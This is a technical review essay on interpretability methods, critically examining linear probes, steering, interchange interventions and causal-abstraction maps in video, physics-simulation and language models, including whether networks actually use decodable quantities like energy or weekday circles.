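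Direction became reliably decodable only about a third of the way through the network, around layer 8 of 24 in the Large version. Speed was decodable from the earliest layers, even though it is a nonlinear function of the two velocity components. A faster ball changes more of the image from frame to frame whichever way it moves, so a network could estimate speed without first finding the velocity.

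The direction probe reached an R² of 0.97. If the layer held only the two velocity components, a linear probe would reach ⟨speed⟩²/⟨speed²⟩ = 16/20, or 0.8, because the speeds vary (the formula is the same as for the oscillator's phase). The layer must therefore contain more than the velocity components, which fits the paper's view that the model separates speed from direction. Probing an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the difference ordinary nonlinear units could account for.

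Linear probes can also detect direction through simple shortcuts. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that linear probes could use the object's position at the first time step to distinguish leftward from rightward motion in its clips. SigLIP, a model of still images, scored 97.4% on this task, close to the 98.8% of an earlier V-JEPA model. Joseph and colleagues drew the starting positions at random for each direction and speed, so these should reveal little about direction. The ball's average position does shift in the direction of motion, but a linear probe using only that average would reach an R² of only about 0.35, assuming the ball stays in view.

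Another experiment indicates that much of the computation of direction happens in the network rather than in the probe. Transformers use attention to combine information from different parts of a video. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby parts of the video in the layers where direction emerges. The direction score fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%.

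The evidence for a circular shape needs more care, because the videos contain only eight directions. A linear probe on 1,024 activations can usually map eight groups of points to any eight positions, including evenly spaced points on a circle, even if the layer has a separate unit for each direction and no circle. Held-out videos don't rule this out if they show the same eight directions. A stronger test would train the probe without one direction and check whether it places that direction correctly between its neighbours.

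Fits in the reverse direction give better evidence. Joseph and colleagues modelled each unit's activation as

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

This curve has three parameters for eight directions, so it cannot fit every pattern. For a unit that responded to only one direction, it would explain just 2/7 of the variance between directions. Most units at the end of the transition fitted the curve well, and the directions they responded to most strongly covered the whole circle. Layer 0 had no such organisation, and speed showed no circular pattern at any stage.

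### How many dimensions the direction code uses

Direction in V-JEPA 2 seems to occupy many more than the two dimensions that a single circular code needs. Joseph and colleagues trained a direction probe, removed the part of the activations that it used, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until the probes failed. They estimate that direction takes up roughly 40 to 50 features where it first emerges and up to 80 near the output. They separately count 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8, compared with 28 for speed.

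These counts measure how widely the information is spread, which is not quite the same as the dimension of the code. Suppose fifty activations all contain the same signal, each with its own amount of noise. The first probe relies mostly on the least noisy activations. Removing its weighted sum leaves some of the signal in the others, so a second probe also works, and perhaps many more do, even though the signal varies along only one line.

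The steering experiments also involved many dimensions. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the activations at layer 8 so that every ball appeared to move at 90°. They built the change from probes trained on 240 videos and applied it to 103 others. A separate probe, trained only on those 103 videos, then decoded the direction.

| Probes used for steering | Mean error from 90° |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9° |
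| 1 to 5 | more than 50° |
| 20 | 11.9° |

Each probe has a sine and a cosine output, so 20 probes cover 40 dimensions. Changing only the circle found in individual units did not steer the direction effectively. One would expect this if the layer held many partial copies of the direction, since the evaluation probe would still detect the unchanged copies.

The experiment used a probe, rather than V-JEPA 2's own predictions, to measure success. The result shows that probes trained on different videos respond to the same part of the activations, but not that the model relies on that part. A probe can respond to information that the model does not rely on. For example, when Liao and Cao altered the decodable energy in a pendulum model, its next prediction hardly changed.

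### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. They describe these features as linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a plane, but not one-dimensional.

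Their circular probe is a linear map from the activations to (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)), where a is the number of the day. For months, 12 replaces 7. They first reduced the activations to the five directions of greatest variance to avoid overfitting, but with only seven days a probe can still fit a false order. If the average activations for the days vary along all five directions, a linear probe with a constant explains 5/6 of the variance in the circle coordinates, on average, when the days go round the circle in random order. For twelve months it explains 5/11. A control with shuffled orders would be useful, especially for weekdays.

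Besides scoring the probe, Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle. They asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer, so the models used information in the plane. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, so a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

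Circles can also arise without calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found them in simple word vectors trained only on which words appear near each other. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that, under this symmetry, the vectors consist of cosine and sine pairs at several frequencies, with the lowest frequency strongest for months. The circle largely survived when they removed every sentence containing two months, because other seasonal words still showed the pattern. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result to other symmetries, including those behind the circle of fifths in music.

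Llama-3.1-8B appears to do calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the model found the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied activations from the plain sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The sum appeared at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

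Feucht and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum with every period from 1 to 150, and reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal addition. A researcher who looked only for a period of 12 at that layer could have missed the code the model was using.

The points between two days may also mean something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama's activations along a smooth curve through the weekdays, and the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours. Both changes were made at layer 28, close to the output.

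Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment at layer 2 and found that the model's behaviour stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between, instead of changing smoothly. They also tested Engels and colleagues' suggestion that positions between days might represent the time of day. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the weekday plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

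Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. They acknowledge that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity might behave differently. Researchers could check this with a pendulum or a rolling ball. They would test the probe at angles missing from its training data, then move the activations to those angles and see whether the predicted motion changes to match.

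## Whether the network uses the energy a probe finds

A network can hold the finished energy and never use it. Suppose that network B, which stores x, v and E, has to predict the oscillator's position a time Δ later. The correct answer is

x cos Δ + v sin Δ

so the output layer doesn't need the third activation and can give it a weight of zero. A linear probe still recovers E perfectly, but changing E to any other value would leave the prediction as it was.

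It therefore helps to separate three claims:

- A probe can compute the energy from the activations. This holds for every layer that keeps the state, including network A's.
- The layer contains the finished energy, as network B's does.
- The network's output depends on that stored energy.

A probe on frozen activations cannot establish that the network uses the energy the probe finds. Researchers test this by intervening, that is, by changing the activations inside the network and observing how its output changes.

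### The interchange intervention

Liao and Cao give one state the decoded energy of another and run the network on from there. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for energy with weights w, and scale the weights to unit length: û = w/|w|.
2. Take a target state s and a donor state s′, and replace the target's component along û with the donor's: h\* = h(s) + û (û·h(s′) − û·h(s)).
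3. Run the remaining layers on h\* and record Δg, the change in some number g taken from the output.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and correlate Δg with the difference in energy, ΔE = E(s′) − E(s).

The result is τ = corr(Δg, ΔE). A direction is "load-bearing" if τ is close to 1, meaning the output follows the donor's energy, and "inert" if τ is close to 0. In network B, û picks out the third activation, so the edit replaces E with E′ and leaves x and v unchanged.

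Because τ is a correlation, it does not measure the size of the change. Even a tiny change gives τ = 1 if it follows ΔE exactly, and τ is undefined if the output does not change. Liao and Cao therefore also report the slope of Δg against ΔE, and they repeat the edits along random directions for comparison.

### Decodable energy with no measured effect

The main experiment uses a small MLP trained to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but editing the energy direction gave a τ of −0.01 for the next-state prediction. A new output head was then trained on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning point (the largest angle it reaches), which depends only on the energy. The same edits gave a τ of 0.97 for this head.

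Liao and Cao repeated the test on other systems, including Poseidon-B, a pretrained network with 158 million parameters that predicts fluid flow. The last column below is for heads trained to predict the conserved quantity or an equivalent.

| System | Quantity | Linear R² | τ, next state | τ, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
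| Wave | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| "Central force" orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| "Kepler" orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| "Kepler" orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

They conclude that these networks represent energy without using it to predict the next state, and that whether a network uses it depends on the training objective. The general warning is sound, as network B shows, but the experiments support the specific conclusions less well than it appears from the table.

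The wave's R² of 0.99 comes from a network trained on an energy-related target, so it is not an example of energy that is present but unused. The network trained to predict the wave's next state reached only 0.13. That score and the 0.003 from the pendulum's two-number bottleneck suggest that a network can learn to predict motion without representing the energy linearly.

### Why the new head responds

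The high values in the last column are close to guaranteed. Suppose that the new head is linear and has learned the same weights as the probe. The edit then changes its output by

Δg = (w·û)(û·h(s′) − û·h(s)) = w·h(s′) − w·h(s)

which is the difference between the probe's predictions for the two states. If those predictions are perfect, Δg equals ΔE and τ is 1. For a less accurate least-squares probe, τ is the square root of R².

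The derivation does not depend on how the network was trained. On the wide, untrained ReLU layer, a linear probe for the oscillator's energy has an R² of 0.915. A linear head on that layer would give a τ of 0.96, about the same as the pendulum's 0.97. A high τ therefore shows that the head uses the direction, as expected of a head trained to output energy from activations that contain it.

The heads can be nonlinear, though. The head on Poseidon-B predicted kinetic energy with an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe, so it is probably nonlinear. Such a head is another flexible probe, which can calculate the energy from the stored state while making little use of the direction that the linear probe found. This may be why τ was only 0.31 for the circuit.

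In either case, adding the head does not change the network that predicts the next state. The two columns therefore compare two output heads and do not show that training changed how a network uses energy. A better test would train whole networks on different targets and compare them, as Liao and Cao did when they measured how well energy could be decoded from the wave models.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. A second analysis of the pendulum, using an estimator the researchers call more conservative, gave a τ of 0.17 instead of 0.97. When they varied the network's width, τ for an energy head peaked at 0.70 with 16 hidden units and fell to 0.19 with 64, while R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the fall to wider networks storing the energy in more places, so editing one direction leaves other copies intact.

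### How symmetry can hide a real effect

The values near zero have a different problem, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose that a network really does use its stored energy, and that its prediction of the next position has the form

g = x·c(E)

where c is some function of the energy. Replacing E with E′ changes the prediction by x[c(E′) − c(E)]. The mirrored state (−x, −v) has the same energy, so the same edit changes its prediction by an equal amount in the opposite direction. If both states are equally common, these changes cancel when averaged, and τ is exactly 0 however strongly the network relies on E.

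The form of g is plausible. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing, so its energy determines its period, and a network could use the energy to compute how far the pendulum moves in one step.

The same cancellation affects any network whose predicted next state changes sign when all positions and velocities do. An accurate model of the pendulum, the circuit, the wave or the orbit should behave this way, and the sign change does not change the energy or angular momentum. Liao and Cao take g to be one coordinate of the predicted next state, so τ would be close to 0 on symmetric data whether or not the network used these quantities.

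Total momentum, unlike energy, changes sign with the prediction in the mirrored state, so symmetry does not force its τ to be zero, and for the wave it was −0.71. Liao and Cao attribute the difference between momentum and energy to algebra. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities, so an edit along its direction changes the output directly, whereas energy is a nonlinear function of the output. But symmetry alone would produce the same difference.

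The paper states that edits along the energy direction change the prediction no more than edits along random directions. But the figures it gives are slopes, which cancel in the same way as τ. Averaging Δg² would avoid this problem because squared changes cannot cancel. Taking g to be the energy of the predicted next state would also avoid it.

None of this shows that the networks do use energy. Liao and Cao point out that the full current state determines the next one, so a network that receives the full state does not need the energy. Their conclusion may well be right, but a τ of zero on these systems is weak evidence for it.

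### Other directions and missing controls

Even a perfect measure of the effect would apply only to the direction edited. Suppose a layer stores E in one activation and E plus a little noise in another, and later layers use only the noisy copy. A least-squares probe puts all its weight on the clean copy, so editing along û does not change the output, although the network depends on energy. Liao and Cao treat their positive values of τ as lower bounds because the networks store energy redundantly, but the same redundancy could also lower τ for the next-state prediction. On the pendulum, they also edited subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions and again found no more effect than with random subspaces. This makes a missed copy less likely, but they measured the effect by its slope here too.

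An edit can also produce activations that no input would. On the untrained ReLU layer, the energy probe gives every unit the same positive weight, so lowering the decoded energy subtracts the same amount from every unit. About half of the units are at zero for any given state, and the edit makes them negative, which a ReLU unit never is. The later layers have never received such values, so their response is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

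The study lists two controls, shuffled energy labels and random directions. It does not report probing an untrained network, so some of the high R² values may not depend much on training.

Several details also lower confidence in the reported numbers. One value of τ, for the total momentum of two masses joined by a spring, is −1.02, but a correlation cannot be below −1. The "central force" and "Kepler" systems obey the same inverse-square law, so they are not independent tests, yet τ for the angular-momentum head is 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other.

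The paper also wrongly describes the Kepler system as chaotic. Two bodies attracting each other by gravity follow fixed ellipses (if neither escapes), and neighbouring orbits drift apart steadily instead of exponentially. The lower R² of 0.80 for the Kepler system's energy may be due to the 1/r term, which is hard to approximate with a weighted sum when the bodies pass close to each other.

Liao and Cao argue that their measure predicts which models will fail on unfamiliar data. They compared twelve models on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. A linear probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve. When the shortcut stopped working, six models failed, with an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six reached 1.00. τ for the energy-type readout minus τ for the model's own prediction was about −0.13 in the first group and 0.66 in the second, and this difference correlated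 with accuracy at 0.97. This is good evidence that R² alone can miss an important difference between models. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the models fall into two groups and any measure that separates them will correlate strongly with accuracy.

### Testing which method a transformer uses

Kantamneni and colleagues had already used interventions on oscillator models in 2024. They asked which numerical method a transformer uses to continue a trajectory. Each candidate method has an intermediate, a quantity it must calculate on the way to the answer, and they set four criteria for concluding that a transformer uses the method:

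1. The activations encode the intermediate.
2. Transformers that encode it better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some layer's activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method would.

They regard the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence.

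They developed the criteria on their simpler task with y = wx, where the intermediate is the slope w. The reverse fit predicts the activations from w and w², so they intervened by replacing the activations with its predictions for w = 0.5. If the transformer uses w, its next answer divided by x should be 0.5 whatever the true slope. The intervention worked fully in 4 of the 25 transformers, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16. Two of the partial successes gave slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if those transformers store w².

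The 16 failures are hard to interpret. Those transformers may solve the task without w, or the intervention may have failed because the fitted activations were too crude.

For the oscillator, the frequency ω₀ and the time step Δt varied from one trajectory to the next, and the transformers had to infer them from earlier positions and velocities. The exact solution for one step is

x′ = x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt)

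v′ = −ω₀x sin(ω₀Δt) + v cos(ω₀Δt)

The four coefficients form a matrix called the matrix exponential, which is the intermediate quantity in the exact method. The two alternative methods are approximations that work well only for short time steps. A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several past points, and a Taylor expansion adds terms with successively higher derivatives at the latest point. The table shows the main result for each criterion.

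| Measure | Multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with prediction quality | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Most variance explained in a layer | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of successful interventions | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with those predicted from a method's intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 transformers still did better than always predicting the average, which is a weak baseline. The errors were also about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. The matrix exponential again worked best when they inserted intermediates for a different time step. They conclude that the transformers probably use it, although other methods may contribute.

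To check whether the rival methods' scores could be by-products, they also generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and tested them for the other two intermediates. The scores were close to those from the real transformers. An R² of 0.67 can therefore arise for an intermediate that the network never forms, just as a high R² for energy can.

The evidence was much weaker for oscillators with friction. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in every layer, and Kantamneni and colleagues report no interventions for this case. They suggest that the transformers may use a method they had not considered.

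They never probed for energy, and the matrix exponential method doesn't require calculating it. When ω₀ = 1, applying the matrix rotates the point (x, v) around a circle, so x² + v², which is proportional to the energy, stays constant without being calculated. A network whose predictions conserve energy may therefore not represent energy at all.

A network can also have access to a conserved quantity and still fail to conserve it. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) gave a generative model of the pendulum a learned version of the energy and nudged each predicted state back towards its starting energy. The energy of the generated motion still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.023, while energies in the data range from about −10 to 4. It varied 36,000 times as much as in the simulator, but that ratio exaggerates the failure because the simulator's energy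 varies only through numerical error.

### A nonlinear map can do the computing

Liao and Cao's intervention edits the activations along a straight line. If a network stores energy in a curved form, researchers might want a more flexible edit. Causal abstraction, a method that matches an algorithm's variables to parts of a network, allows this with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that gives the activations new coordinates. Researchers apply φ, replace one coordinate with its value from a donor, and map the result back with φ⁻¹.

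Network A shows what can go wrong. It stores only x and v, and it predicts the next state correctly from them. Let φ convert the state to its energy E and phase α. This map is invertible everywhere except at the rest position. Replacing E with the donor's E′ and converting back gives

x\* = √(2E′) cos α,  v\* = √(2E′) sin α

The network then predicts the next state of an oscillator with energy E′ and phase α. That prediction has exactly the donor's energy, so the intervention succeeds every time. Network A therefore passes this test for using energy, but φ calculates the energy and φ⁻¹ converts it back into the position and velocity that the network uses.

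A meaningless quantity passes this test just as easily. Let φ convert (x, v) to (x, u), where u = x³ − 7v. φ is invertible because v = (x³ − u)/7. An imaginary algorithm stores x and u, recovers v from them and predicts the next state. Replacing u inside network A has exactly the same effect as replacing it in this algorithm, so network A appears to implement the algorithm.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues generalises this. It has five assumptions:

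1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that matches the network to it perfectly. The match holds for interventions that use values real inputs could produce. The assumption that different inputs have different activations is also what lets a flexible probe recover energy from any layer. The countability assumption fails for exact positions and velocities but holds for numbers on a computer, and the two examples with network A do not depend on it.

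The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They measured success by how often the network, after an intervention, gave the answer that the algorithm would give. In one task, a small MLP received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these answers agreed. The match to an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately became much worse in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. Even on an untrained MLP, the most flexible map gave a match above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

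They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task nearly perfectly to models with random weights, and could also match it to trained models too small to learn the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. The success of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

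Not every match succeeded. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, all the maps stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were not flexible enough for this case.

### Ways to restrict the map

One reply is that a map should also work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested a nonlinear map on different sets of names, it failed, which suggests that it had memorised the training names. Testing on new data is a useful safeguard for language tasks, but it doesn't help with energy, because the formula that converts (x, v) to energy and phase works equally well on every new state.

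Researchers can also restrict themselves to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, noting that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But it also cites small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Physics models can store parts of the state nonlinearly too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. In other cases, they see no principled way to decide how flexible a map may be, just as there is no agreed way to choose a family of probes.

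A third proposal is to use theory to decide which maps are acceptable. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues for this in language research. The approach could fail in physics. Energy and phase are standard coordinates for an oscillator, so a physicist would probably accept the map that makes network A appear to use energy.

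### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps are not completely safe either, if researchers choose them for their effect on the output. Return to the version of network B that ignores its third activation. The following coordinates are an invertible linear function of its activations, for any constant k:

E,  x − kE,  v

Replacing the first coordinate with E′ and holding the other two fixed changes x to x + k(E′ − E). The predicted position then changes by k cos Δ (E′ − E), so τ is 1 if k and cos Δ are positive. The prediction changes even though the network does not use the stored energy, because the map ties that energy to x, which the network does use.

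In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) define a parasite feature as a combination of two directions that the network does not connect, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine such directions whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

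To demonstrate this, they looked for a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. They found a linear map for a Pythia model that made the subject's gender control the verb in this way.

They also studied a more plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used a linear map to find a two-dimensional subspace where interventions changed the tens digit as expected. When they removed this subspace, the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.1% on average. They add that language models can compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly relies on the subspace, even though changing it can change the answer.

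This problem affects Liao and Cao's procedure less, because they fit the direction û only to predict energy and fix it before looking at the output. A researcher could also run the removal test on the energy direction in a physics model, by setting the activations' component along it to the average value for every state. They would then measure how much the next-state predictions worsen, compared with removing random directions along which the activations vary as much. Prediction errors do not cancel between mirrored states, so this test would avoid the symmetry problem with τ.
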